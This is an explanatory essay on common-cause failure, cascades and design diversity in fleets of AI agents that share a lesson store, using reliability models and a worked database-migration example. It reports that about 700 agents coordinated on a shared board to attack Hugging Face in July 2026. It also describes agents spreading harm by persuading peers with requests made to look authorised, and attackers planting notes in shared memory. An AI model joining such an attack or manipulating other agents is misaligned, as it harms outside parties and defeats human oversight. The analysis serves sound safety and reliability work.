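# Common-Mode Failure and Design Diversity in AI Agents That Share What They Learn

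## How fleets of agents come to share what they learn

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and choose its next step based on the results. The model is called the base model, and the software, which supplies tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness. Companies now run fleets, which are groups of many agents doing similar work, usually on one or a few base models. Increasingly, they also give a fleet a lesson store, a database of notes, rules or skills from past work that agents consult when they start a new task.

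Common-mode failure is the failure of several components in the same way, usually from one cause. A classic remedy is design diversity, in which engineers deliberately design or build components that back one another up in different ways. Whether that remedy suits agents that learn from one another depends a good deal on how lessons pass between them.

Such stores are already in commercial use. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) described one that serves coding agents, code-review agents and command-line agents. Two months later, GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers on its Pro and Pro+ plans (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic offers "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and pulls lessons from several agents into memory (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).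 In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) argue that this sort of memory is now working data that other agents act on hours or days later, rather than conversation history.

### The life of one lesson

In this invented example, an online shop uses a fleet of coding agents to maintain its software, and one agent has to rename a column in the database's orders table. The agent writes a migration, a short script that changes the structure of a database, to rename the column in a single step. It then updates the shop's program to use the new name and runs the tests, which pass. The change goes live at night, while the site is switched off for maintenance, and nothing breaks.

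The same procedure would do damage during the day, when dozens of copies of the program serve customers at once. The copies switch to new code a few at a time over several minutes, and any copy still on the old code would query a column that no longer exists. The safe but slower procedure is to add the new column, keep both columns in sync for a while, and drop the old one later.

The next step is to decide whether the run succeeded. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for web browsing and software tasks in which a language model reads the task and the record of the run, then labels the run a success or a failure without a correct answer to compare against. The shop's evaluator works the same way. It reads a record full of passing tests and labels the run a success.

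A careful evaluator can sometimes do better, because the record of a run often contains more than its outcome. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because they rely on the model's annotations. The shop's evaluator has less to work with, because the record of a run with the site switched off contains no evidence of what would happen with the site on.

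Next a model writes the lesson down. ReasoningBank draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, often several from one run, and gives each a title, a one-sentence description and a body. In the shop's case, the model titles the note "Rename database columns in one migration" and writes in the body that no transition period is necessary. The note is accurate about one night's work but wrong as a general rule. Some systems store a fuller package called a skill. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable module, kept outside the model's parameters, that sets out a workflow, tool use and the relevant constraints.

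Then the note enters the store. Ouyang and colleagues add it to what is there. In other designs, a model compares the new note with similar notes already in the store and may replace or delete some of them. With Anthropic's dreaming, developers can choose to review changes before they take effect. But when Margalit and colleagues tested their production memory service, MemClaw, they found that a filter against near-duplicates could reject a note that contradicted an older one before the component for resolving contradictions had processed it. At the shop, a later correction might read "Rename database columns in two migrations". Such a filter could well discard it because it differs from the wrong note by little more than a word.

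A week later a second agent gets the job of renaming a column in the payments table. The harness turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and fetches the stored notes whose embeddings are closest. ReasoningBank places these notes in the agent's instructions before it starts. The two jobs look almost alike, so the wrong note comes back near the top and the agent writes a one-step migration. This time the change goes live at noon, and customers cannot pay. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent can replay a skill learned from one success in a situation that the skill no longer fits.

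GitHub's designers anticipated bad notes, so each note cites supporting lines of code, which the harness prompts the agent to check before relying on the note. When GitHub planted notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent places, its agents caught and corrected them in every test case. This check helps against stale and forged notes, but the migration note would be harder to catch. Its citation would lead to a genuine script that did rename a column in one step, and the mistake is in generalising from that script. GitHub's system also supplies the most recent notes for a code repository instead of the most similar ones, and it encourages an agent that finds a note useful to store it again with a fresh date, so a plausible but wrong note could stay among the most recent for a long time.

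### What a fleet shares besides the store

Besides the store, which attracts attention because it is new, the shop's agents share at least a base model, a harness, a retrieval method, an evaluator and a task specification.

The first thing agents can share is a base model. Two agents on the same model might both write the one-step migration without a note prompting them, if the training data favoured it. Wang and colleagues remark that replicas of one model tend to share errors, so copies of an agent make poor checks on one another.

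Harness faults can be more mundane and just as widespread. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, Magentic-One, in a public collection of failures. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Changing the lesson store would not have prevented this. They found the fault with a plain text search, so the finding does not depend on a model's annotations.

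The retrieval method determines which notes each agent sees. Suppose all the agents use the same similarity measure and the harness supplies only the five top-ranked notes. If, for requests to rename a column, the measure ranks a wrong note among those five and a better note sixth, every agent given such a request will see the wrong note and miss the better one.

The evaluator and the specification are usually linked. Anthropic lets a developer write a rubric for good work, and a separate grader scores the agent's output against it in its own context window (the text that a model has before it). The agent's reasoning therefore cannot sway the score, but the agent and the grader still depend on the same rubric. Suppose the shop's rubric requires passing tests but doesn't require the site to keep working while the program updates. The grader will then approve every one-step migration from every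 agent, and each approval can yield another note in favour of the wrong rule. Wang and colleagues advise that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker did not use. Here that would mean testing the migration against a running copy of the site.

### What sharing is worth

Companies accept these links because memory helps. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed only the memory around the base model. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58.3% to 76.1% on a benchmark of tool-using dialogue in a retail setting. GitHub ran a randomised comparison on its users, and developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the shared store, compared with 83% when it had none. Neither result isolates the effect of sharing, because Yu and colleagues studied memory without exchange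 between agents and GitHub's comparison group had no memory of any kind.

In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the cleaner comparison, between agents with only a private memory and agents that also had a shared pool. They divided 252 web-navigation tasks among 20 simulated users so that each task was on a website that its user had no past experience of but another user did. The score was the share of steps on which the agent chose both the right page element and the right action. With only private memory, agents on four base models scored between 40.7% and 45.3%. Sharing added between 2.35 and 4.10 percentage points.

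That is a fair measure of how much sharing can help an agent that lacks its own experience. The gain shrank as private experience grew. When users already had notes on nearly all the websites they would visit, sharing made effectively no difference to the score (−0.13 points).

The source of the lessons mattered too. In the main test, they came from correct human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with recordings of agents at work, the agents with the shared pool lost 5.90 points and those with private memory lost only 1.53. The 4.37-point difference is about as large as the biggest gain from sharing. Hu and colleagues caution that the private notes concerned other websites and so had less influence, but a fleet that learns from itself is closer to the test with agent recordings than to the one with human demonstrations. In a separate test on personal-service tasks, agents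 learned from their own runs and sharing still raised average success by 1.25 to 2.46 points. However, only runs that the benchmark scored as fully successful entered the pool, and the shop has no such scorer.

### Faults, failures and votes

A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is wrong behaviour that the defect produces on some input. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which gives the standard definitions, adds an intermediate term, error, for the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. It calls a fault dormant until it causes an error and active once it does. The shop's wrong note is a fault, and it is dormant until an agent retrieves it and plans a one-step migration. That plan is the error, and the failure occurs when customers cannot pay. A fault can stay dormant in the store for months,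 and counting failures during that time does not reveal it.

Engineers who cannot remove every fault try to tolerate the rest through redundancy. They use more components than the job needs, so that the others can make up for one that fails. In majority voting, for example, three versions of a program receive the same input, and the system adopts any answer that at least two of them give.

Suppose each version fails on a randomly chosen input with probability *p* = 0.01, and suppose the failures are independent, so that one version's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Count the system as failed whenever two or more versions fail. All three fail together with probability *p*³. Exactly two fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), since there are three ways to choose the version that works. Adding the two gives

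3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.000001 = 0.000298,

or about 0.0003. Three versions that each fail once in a hundred inputs make a system that fails about once in 3,400.

All of that improvement comes from multiplying *p* by itself, which is valid only if the agents fail independently. Suppose three of the shop's agents have read the wrong note, each writes a migration, and the shop adopts the majority's version. All three make the same mistake, so the vote doesn't catch it. If the three always fail on the same inputs, the majority fails with probability 0.01, the same as a single agent, so the two extra agents add no reliability. For these three to match three independent agents, shared lessons would have to cut each agent's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0003. The gains that Hu and colleagues measured are far smaller.

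Most fleets do not vote. Their agents work on different tasks, so failing together harms them in another way. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each day, and on nearly every day the number will be between 3 and 20. If they always fail together, all 1,000 will fail on about one day in 100, and none will fail on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases. A company can staff for ten failed migrations a day, but it may not survive 1,000 at once, and it could go a long time beforehand without seeing any failures.

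Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers call the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause the beta factor, and experiments with agents have begun to show how far one wrong lesson can spread. A company that wants to keep the benefits of learning could build its agents on different base models or harnesses, in the hope that a note that misleads one agent will not mislead the others. Or it could divide the shared store of notes by customer, task or model family, so that fewer agents read any given note, but it would give up some of the benefit that Hu and colleagues measured. Would either approach make agents less likely to fail together?

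## Common-cause failure and the limit it sets on redundancy

How much different agents or divided stores could help depends on what makes the agents fail together. Engineers sort the possibilities under three names.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components because of one shared cause. For example, a river might flood a plant's basement, seizing a pump and shorting out a battery charger. Those two machines fail in different ways. If a maintenance crew packs two identical valves with the wrong grease and both stick shut, the failure is also common-mode, because the valves fail in the same way. In their teaching slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen treat common-mode failures as a subcategory of common-cause failures and cascades as a separate class.

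In a cascade, one component's failure causes another's. For example, when two pumps share the flow through a pipe and one seizes, the other overheats because it has to carry the whole flow. A cascade differs from a common-cause failure in that the second component would have survived if the first had kept working. In the flood, protecting the pump would not have saved the battery charger.

The shop's migration note can produce all three kinds of failure. If ten agents read it and each writes a one-step migration at midday, the failures have a common cause, and they are also common-mode because every agent makes the same mistake. If another agent reads in the note that no transition period is necessary and deletes an old payment interface on the day it adds the new one, its failure has the same cause but a different form, so it is not common-mode. A cascade would occur if one bad migration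 made the payments table unreadable and the agent that issues refunds each evening failed as a result, even though that agent never read the note.

A lesson store can also blur the line between cascading and common-cause failures. If the evaluator approves a failed migration, a second wrong note may enter the store as a result. When later agents follow that note and fail, their failures are part of a cascade because the first failure helped cause them. They also have a common cause, because the agents all read the same note.

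The timing of failures also matters. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish shocks from shared stresses such as heat or vibration, which can wear out components at different rates. Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that in reactor safety systems, common-mode hardware failures are often spread over time, while identical software in redundant systems can fail simultaneously. A bad note can cause failures of either kind. Agents that rename columns on different days will fail on different days, and the shop can withdraw the note after the first outage. But if three agents vote on one migration, they all use the note on the same job, and the shop gets no warning before they fail.

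### The beta-factor model

A 1-out-of-2 system is a redundant pair that fails only if both members fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to work. An agent that writes a migration and another that reviews it are roughly such a pair, because a mistake by the writer harms customers only if the reviewer misses it.

In the 1970s the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to work out what a shared cause does to redundancy. Let each component fail on a demand with probability *p*. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that hit all the redundant components at once, and the rest are independent. The shared causes take out the pair with probability β*p*. Each component also fails on its own with probability (1 − β)*p*, so both do so with probability (1 − β)²*p*². Adding the two gives approximately

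(1 − β)²*p*² + β*p*.

The sum counts twice the rare demand on which both things happen, but for small *p* the error is negligible. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.05, it comes to

0.95² × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000009 + 0.00005,

or about 0.000051. Independent components would give 0.000001. The pair therefore fails about 51 times as often as a calculation based on independence suggests, even though 95% of each component's failures are its own.

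Adding components beyond the second hardly helps. With *n* components, the independent term becomes ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but β*p* does not change. One component fails once in 1,000 demands, two fail together about once in 19,600, and three fail together about once in 20,000. Adding more cannot bring the failure rate below β*p*, which is 0.00005 here.

Cutting β is far more useful. Halving it to 0.025 lowers the pair's failure probability from 0.000051 to about 0.000026. The two terms are about equal when β equals *p*, so for these components a β of only 0.001 would make the pair twice as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were independent.

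The hard floor follows from a strong assumption in the beta-factor model, that a component either fails individually or fails with its entire group. The model cannot represent a shared cause that disables two components out of three. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, the documentation for a reliability-analysis program, explains this assumption and also describes an alpha model, which gives a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures. In the alpha model, an extra component can help whenever a shared cause does not disable it. Something like this model would probably suit a lesson store better, since some agents will not retrieve a bad note and others will retrieve it and ignore it. Redundancy would still be limited by the notes that mislead every agent in the group.

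### Why nobody has a β for a lesson store

For hardware, engineers estimate β from operating records. If 5 of 100 failures of a type of valve occurred in events that disabled the whole group, β is 0.05. Such events are rare, so several countries have pooled their records from nuclear plants since 1994. An analyst can then multiply a general β by the failure rate of a particular plant's valves. Regulators also use such figures.

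O'Connor and Mosleh criticize the method even for hardware. In *A General Cause Based Methodology*, they argue that the popular models cover only identical components and leave out a particular system's defences. The first omission would matter in a fleet that mixed base models, and the second in a fleet that checked notes against the code before using them.

Past failures are weaker evidence about β for a lesson store than for a valve. A valve design stays much the same for years, so a failure in one plant is evidence about the next. A lesson store changes whenever an agent writes to it, and one new note can change β. Shared failures are also hard to count. If the evaluator has the same blind spot as the agents, it will record those failures as successes. And because most agents work on different tasks, ordinary logs rarely show whether two of them would have failed on the same one.

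A company could estimate how the shared store affects joint failures by giving identical tasks to pairs of agents, with and without the store, and counting how often both agents fail. The estimate would apply only to the tasks tested and to that store on the day of the test.

Waiting for a fleet-wide failure is a poor way to estimate how likely one is. If the chance were 3% in any week, independently of other weeks, a company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 weeks. It would therefore need nearly two years without a failure to rule out a weekly risk that high with about 95% confidence, and by then it would probably have replaced its base model and most of its notes.

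### From a redundant pair to a fleet

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) examine how shared causes of failure affect a whole fleet of agents that mostly do separate jobs. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They describe the paper as preliminary and its parameters as illustrative. They chose the numbers to show how the mathematics behaves and did not estimate them from any real fleet. Their simulations check the formulas, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

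In one numerical example, the agents share a base model. Each agent's own mishaps cause an average loss of 0.15, on an arbitrary scale. On 3% of occasions, a shock such as a bad update to the base model adds 1 to every agent's loss. The average loss per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

Nagaraj and Lee are more interested in the bad occasions, and they measure them by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, here the worst 5%. In a very large fleet, the agents' own mishaps average out to almost exactly 0.15 every time. The worst 5% of occasions then include all of the 3% on which the shock arrives, so three-fifths of them carry the extra loss. The expected shortfall is 0.15 + 3/5 × 1 = 0.75, more than four times the average loss. In general it is

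μ + *Ms*/(1 − τ),

where μ is the average loss from an agent's own mishaps, *M* the cost of the shock to each agent, *s* its probability and 1 − τ the share of occasions that count as the worst. The number of agents does not appear, so a larger fleet does nothing to lower this floor. Without the shock, the figure would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

The proof assumes that the agents' own losses are independent of one another and of the shock, and that the shock occurs no more often than the occasions counted as the worst (*s* ≤ 1 − τ). Its most important assumption is that the shock reaches the whole fleet. The conclusion follows almost directly from this, since a loss that every agent bears at once cannot average out. The same formula shows how much limiting a shock's reach could help. If a bad note reached only a tenth of the agents, and the others encountered no bad note of their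 own, the result would be 0.21 instead of 0.75.

Nagaraj and Lee find that when harm cannot be undone, as when an agent in their example coding fleet deletes a live database, checking afterwards does not lower the floor. Only removing the power to do the damage, or reducing the share of agents exposed to the shared cause, lowers it. The claim about checking is partly a matter of definition, because they assume that detection comes after the act. Requiring a person to approve each deletion before it runs counts as prevention in their scheme.

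### How far a failure spreads

The important quantity for cascades is the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that one failing agent directly causes to fail. Nagaraj and Lee calculate it as *R* = *cq*, where *c* is the average number of connections per agent and *q* is the probability that a failure crosses a connection.

If *R* is below one, an outbreak stays small however large the fleet is. Above one, it can take over a sizeable share of the fleet. Call that share *S*. In a large outbreak, the average agent has *RS* connections over which the failure would reach it, and it escapes with probability e^(−*RS*). The share that escapes is also 1 − *S*, so

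*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*).

At *R* = 1.2 the solution is 31% of the fleet, and at *R* = 2 it is 80%. A large outbreak is never certain, though. At *R* = 1.2, about 69% of failures that start at a random agent die out early, so a company could see several die out and wrongly conclude that its fleet was safe.

The shop is roughly parallel if we count bad notes instead of failing agents. Suppose agents retrieve each bad note 40 times before someone deletes it, and one retrieval in 20 leads to a bad migration that the evaluator approves and that a model uses to write another bad note. Then *R* = 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the bad notes multiply. If a better evaluator stopped three-quarters of those new notes, *R* would fall to 0.5, and an initial bad note would lead to an average of one more in total before the chain died out.

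Dividing a fleet into isolated blocks also limits the damage. With *R* = 2 and four equal blocks, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach 20% of the fleet instead of 80%. Nagaraj and Lee warn that this limit applies to each starting point, so an attacker who starts an outbreak in every block still reaches 80% of the fleet. Accidents could have the same effect if agents in different blocks share a base model and independently make the same mistake.

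These results assume that any two agents are equally likely to be connected, that the first failure strikes at random, and that a failure crosses each connection independently. In a lesson store, by contrast, agents connect through one hub, and a note that misleads one agent is more likely to mislead another of the same kind. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not at exactly the same value.

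Different base models should help here, since an attack written for one piece of software often fails against another, which lowers *q*. But agents can also spread harm by persuasion, asking another agent in ordinary language to do something harmful and making the request look authorised. Nagaraj and Lee suspect that such requests carry over between models more easily because they are written for a task, not a particular implementation. In their example, the technical route alone has a branching ratio of 0.8, below the threshold of one for a large outbreak. Persuasion adds 0.4, bringing the total to 1.2, which is enough for a large outbreak. Adding the ratios is valid only if an agent compromised by persuasion then spreads harm by both routes. If it spreads harm by persuasion alone, a large outbreak requires one of the two ratios to exceed one by itself, so the fleet in the example is safe.

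Lessons in the shared store are also written in ordinary language, so if the suspicion is right, using different base models would protect a fleet of agents less against bad lessons than against technical attacks.

### Common risk among different models

Nagaraj and Lee show that, under an assumption nobody has yet tested, a fleet of agents could fail together even if each ran on a different model.

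In this model, each agent's loss is the sum of its own part and a fraction λ of the average loss among the other agents, where λ represents how strongly an agent follows its peers. The fleet's average loss is then the average of the agents' own parts divided by 1 − λ. A constant λ therefore magnifies existing risk, doubling it at λ = 0.5. It creates no common risk in a large fleet, because the agents' own losses average out before they are multiplied.

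The result changes if agents follow one another more closely under stress. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model, prompt or tool, and set λ at 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in bad ones, which occur on 3% of occasions. The average loss across the fleet is 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.375 in bad ones. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of occasions is 0.292, against a long-run average loss of 0.173. Adding agents does not close that gap, and neither does making their models more different, since they already share none.

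At the shop, this might happen during a big sale, when the agents are short of time and copy one another's migrations instead of working out their own. Mistakes that would have stayed with one agent then spread to the others.

Although the agents in the calculation are different models, they are not fully independent, because stress reaches them all at the same moment and they all respond by deferring more. The common cause is in their surroundings rather than in the agents themselves, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge when they attribute the risk to a shared state and a shared rule for responding to it. They conjecture that λ rises under stress. The evidence they cite, a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), is mildly reassuring about normal conditions but did not test models under stress. Language models followed their own private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51%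 for finance professionals. Models instructed to maximise profit did begin to follow the crowd when it was profitable, though not readily.

If the conjecture holds, a company could narrow the gap between the expected shortfall and the average by splitting its fleet into groups that do not interact. The gap falls from 0.119 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. These figures assume that stress affects each group independently, but a sale would affect all of them at once.

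### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review published by the research institute METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI accepted METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

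The incident may have been a common-cause failure, a cascade or both. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it primarily to one model, an internal research prototype. This suggests a common cause, since copies of one model may well act alike in the same situation. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the review, describes a typical path in which an agent came across the board and then joined. That looks more like a cascade, in which the conduct of earlier agents drew in later ones.

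A cascade and a common cause most likely both contributed, but the totals cannot show how much each did. About 58% of the agents on the board joined. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a cascade with a branching ratio of 1.5 would reach 58% of a fleet, but so would a common cause that gave each agent an independent 58% chance of joining. The beta-factor model fits badly in either case, because some 500 agents on the board did not take part.

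Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that, for fleets in general, totals alone cannot distinguish a hidden common factor from contagion or from agents responding to one another. Distinguishing them requires deliberately changing something, such as which agents can communicate. For this incident, one would need to know how many copies of the prototype would have attacked without the board, and how many agents on other models would have joined after reading it. Closing the board would have prevented most of the harm if few copies would have acted alone, but it would have left hundreds of separate attackers if most would have.

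## Three uses of diversity: outvoting, detecting and containing failures

The usual advice for agents that fail together is to make them less alike, which can help in three ways. When several agents do the same task, those that get it right can outvote one that gets it wrong. A disagreement between two agents can also signal a failure, even if nobody knows which is right. And when every agent has its own task, differences between agents can limit how many fail at once. A company can have one of these benefits without the others, and they cost different amounts.

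### Outvoting

In N-version programming, several teams write programs separately from one specification, and a majority vote among the programs' results determines each output. At least three versions have to process every input, so the software costs roughly three times as much to write and to run. John Regehr, a computer scientist who tests compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine code), describes a less expensive case in a blog post, *Independence in N-Version Programming*. Dozens of C compilers already exist, so an engineer could compile one control program with several of them and take a majority vote on the compiled programs' outputs, much as aircraft already carry hardware in triplicate.

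Agents are easy to copy, so the online shop could put three of them on every migration, but the voter is harder to build. Three correct migrations may share no lines of code, so the voter would have to compare their effects on a copy of the database. It would also have to compare them while the migrations run, because a one-step rename and a gradual one produce the same final table and differ only in whether customers can pay in the meantime.

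Any fault that leads most of the voters to the same wrong answer defeats the vote. If two of the three give different wrong answers, no answer has a majority, and the shop at least gets a warning. The agents also have to vote without seeing one another's answers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that can see earlier votes may conform to them, so three votes may provide little more information than one.

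### Disagreement as an alarm

Compiler testing is probably the best example of using diversity to detect failures. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A script translates each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares their checksums, which are numbers calculated from the final values of the program's variables. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One version of the compiler GCC mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

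Two versions are enough to detect a failure, and a company can run both on only a sample of jobs. But someone has to investigate each disagreement, and the comparison works only where there is a single right answer. The C standard lists 191 undefined and 52 unspecified behaviours, on which two correct compilers may differ. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from producing programs that avoid these behaviours. Agents' tasks rarely have a single right answer, so a fleet that compared whole answers would raise many false alarms. It would do better to compare something narrow, such as whether the site stays up during the change.

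Disagreement between systems can serve as an alarm even when a vote can't identify the right answer. Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing*, recalls a test on which six compilers split three to three, which revealed that something was wrong but not which answer was correct. In live use, the shop would also need a safe response to the alarm, such as holding the migration until a person has looked at it.

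Detection fails when every version gives the same wrong answer. Cuoq wrote a short program to search for a type of rounding error in multiplication and expected a long list of examples. It printed none, whether he compiled it with GCC or with a second compiler, Clang. Both had reduced his test to comparing a number with itself, so it could never find a difference. He noticed that both compilers appeared to use the same component, LLVM, to generate machine code. If so, they agreed because they shared a single bug. Csmith, as Yang and colleagues described it, would have missed the bug anyway because it did not generate calculations with fractional numbers.

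Regehr, who worked on Csmith, is more encouraging. After reporting about 300 bugs, his group had never seen two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. He thinks this is because most of the bugs lay deep in the optimiser, where each compiler works on its own internal version of the program and the C specification hardly matters. He guesses that separately written programs go wrong in similar ways when the difficulty lies in the specification. But he agreed with a reader that comparing compilers could miss a bug they all shared. The three-to-three split also fits badly with his group's experience, unless some of those compilers were related or the test came later.

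If Regehr's guess is right, diversity is unlikely to help detect the mistake in the shop's migration note, because the mistake is about what the job requires. Two agents given a rubric that doesn't mention keeping the site up could easily agree on the wrong migration, even if they run on different base models.

### Containment without a vote

The argument for N-version programming does not carry over unchanged to most deployed fleets, because they have no voter. In a voting system, less correlation between failures means fewer failures overall, because correct versions overrule wrong ones more often. Without a voter, nothing overrules a wrong migration, but diversity can still make it less likely that hundreds go wrong on the same day.

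Diversity can contain failures without running anything extra in parallel. The same 1,000 agents do the same 1,000 tasks, but they are split across several base models or lesson stores. The extra work is in maintaining several kinds of agent. Bradner (2004) illustrated the benefit with operating systems. If an organisation used systems from ten vendors who shared no code, a flaw in one would put only about 10% of its machines at risk, though it might be an important 10%. He considered the point accurate but irrelevant, because he could not see how to find more than about three suitable vendors. Containment fails when a fault reaches more than one group, such as a mistake in a shared specification or a bad note that every kind of agent reads.

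The effect of correlation on a fleet is easy to calculate. Let each of *n* agents fail on a given day with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Count a failing agent as 1 and a working one as 0. Each agent then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, so the variance of the number failing is

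*np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The mean is *np*, which does not depend on ρ. For the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents with *p* = 0.01, it is ten a day whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is about 3 when ρ = 0, about 10 when ρ = 0.01 and about 22 when ρ = 0.05.

With a correlation of 0.05, when one agent fails, the chance that any other fails that day is about 6% instead of 1%. This small correlation has a large effect because 1,000 agents make nearly half a million pairs. Enlarging the fleet does not help, because the standard deviation as a share of the fleet settles at about 2.2% when ρ = 0.05, whereas with independent failures it would shrink towards zero.

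Even so, a company cannot work out from ρ how bad its worst day will be. Suppose that on one day in ten the agents are working with a bad note and about 77 fail, while on the other days two or three fail. That gives a mean of 10 failures a day and a correlation of 0.05. A fleet would have the same mean and correlation if nine or ten agents failed independently on ordinary days and all 1,000 failed about once in five and a half years.

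Lower correlation therefore does not reduce expected failures, and whether it reduces expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If every failed migration costs the shop $500, the average bill is $5,000 a day at any correlation. But harm may grow faster than the number of failures, because engineers fall behind and customers leave. If harm equals the square of the number of failures, average daily harm is the variance of that number plus the square of its mean, which is about 110 when failures are independent and 604 when ρ = 0.05.

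There is good reason to expect such harm. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, points out that correlated errors can compound over time when agents act on a shared state. In a market, for instance, one agent's mistaken sale changes the price the next agent sees.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If one wrong note causes 50 failed migrations, engineers have one note to find and delete, whereas 50 unrelated mistakes need 50 diagnoses. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, uses this advantage of uniformity by proposing that many copies of the same application watch for flaws and attacks and notify one another, since what happens to one copy could happen to the rest. For small, reversible mistakes, a company might reasonably prefer failures that share one cause.

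### The argument against monoculture

A monoculture is a population in which nearly every member is of the same kind. The best-known case against monoculture in computing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft. It starts from the premise that society cannot function without networked computers, and that an attacker who takes over one computer can use it to attack others. If most computers have the same flaws, an attack that works on one will work on most others. In 2002 Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States, and worms such as Slammer had spread quickly because their targets were so predictable.

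Geer and colleagues' most important premise for fleets is that redundancy protects well against random faults but hardly at all against cascades, because a spare computer with the same flaw falls to the same attack. They argued that protection against cascades requires more than one kind of computer. They did not expect the market to supply that variety, because customers were locked in to Windows, so they wanted governments to intervene.

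In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010) later found flaws in the report, which he had co-written, including its assumption that computers with the same operating system are the same in every way that matters. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the rest had different firewalls, updates and settings. Agents on one base model also differ in their tools, instructions and notes, so they won't necessarily fail together.

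A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why common products suffer more from malicious software: they are more attractive targets, and infections spread faster among them. Similarly, Nagaraj and Lee argue that the risk from a model shared by a fleet of agents rises with the fleet's size if a larger fleet gives an attacker more to gain but takes no more effort to attack. Both reasons apply to a note that an attacker plants in a lesson store, but only the faster spread applies to an honest mistake.

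Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that the conventional view of monocultures is too simple, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Their fuller reasoning is in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, the report of a workshop they ran for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. According to the report, a monoculture helps against attacks that exploit mistakes in how an administrator has set up a machine, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully. It makes matters worse when attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. When attacks exploit the trust between machines on a network, diversity can help the attacker, who needs to break into only one machine and has a wider choice of weaknesses.

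To deal with software flaws, the workshop participants proposed using a tool to randomly change details of each copy of a program, such as where it stores data in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that depends on those details then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on which attacks are most common, and the participants had no data on that.

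This remedy transfers poorly to lesson stores. Random changes work because the attack depends on details that do not matter to the program's purpose. A wrong note does damage through its meaning, and rewording it for each agent would preserve the meaning. According to the report, its diversity defence has a similar limit and does not protect against attacks that exploit the intended meaning of a common interface.

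### Monoculture in machine learning

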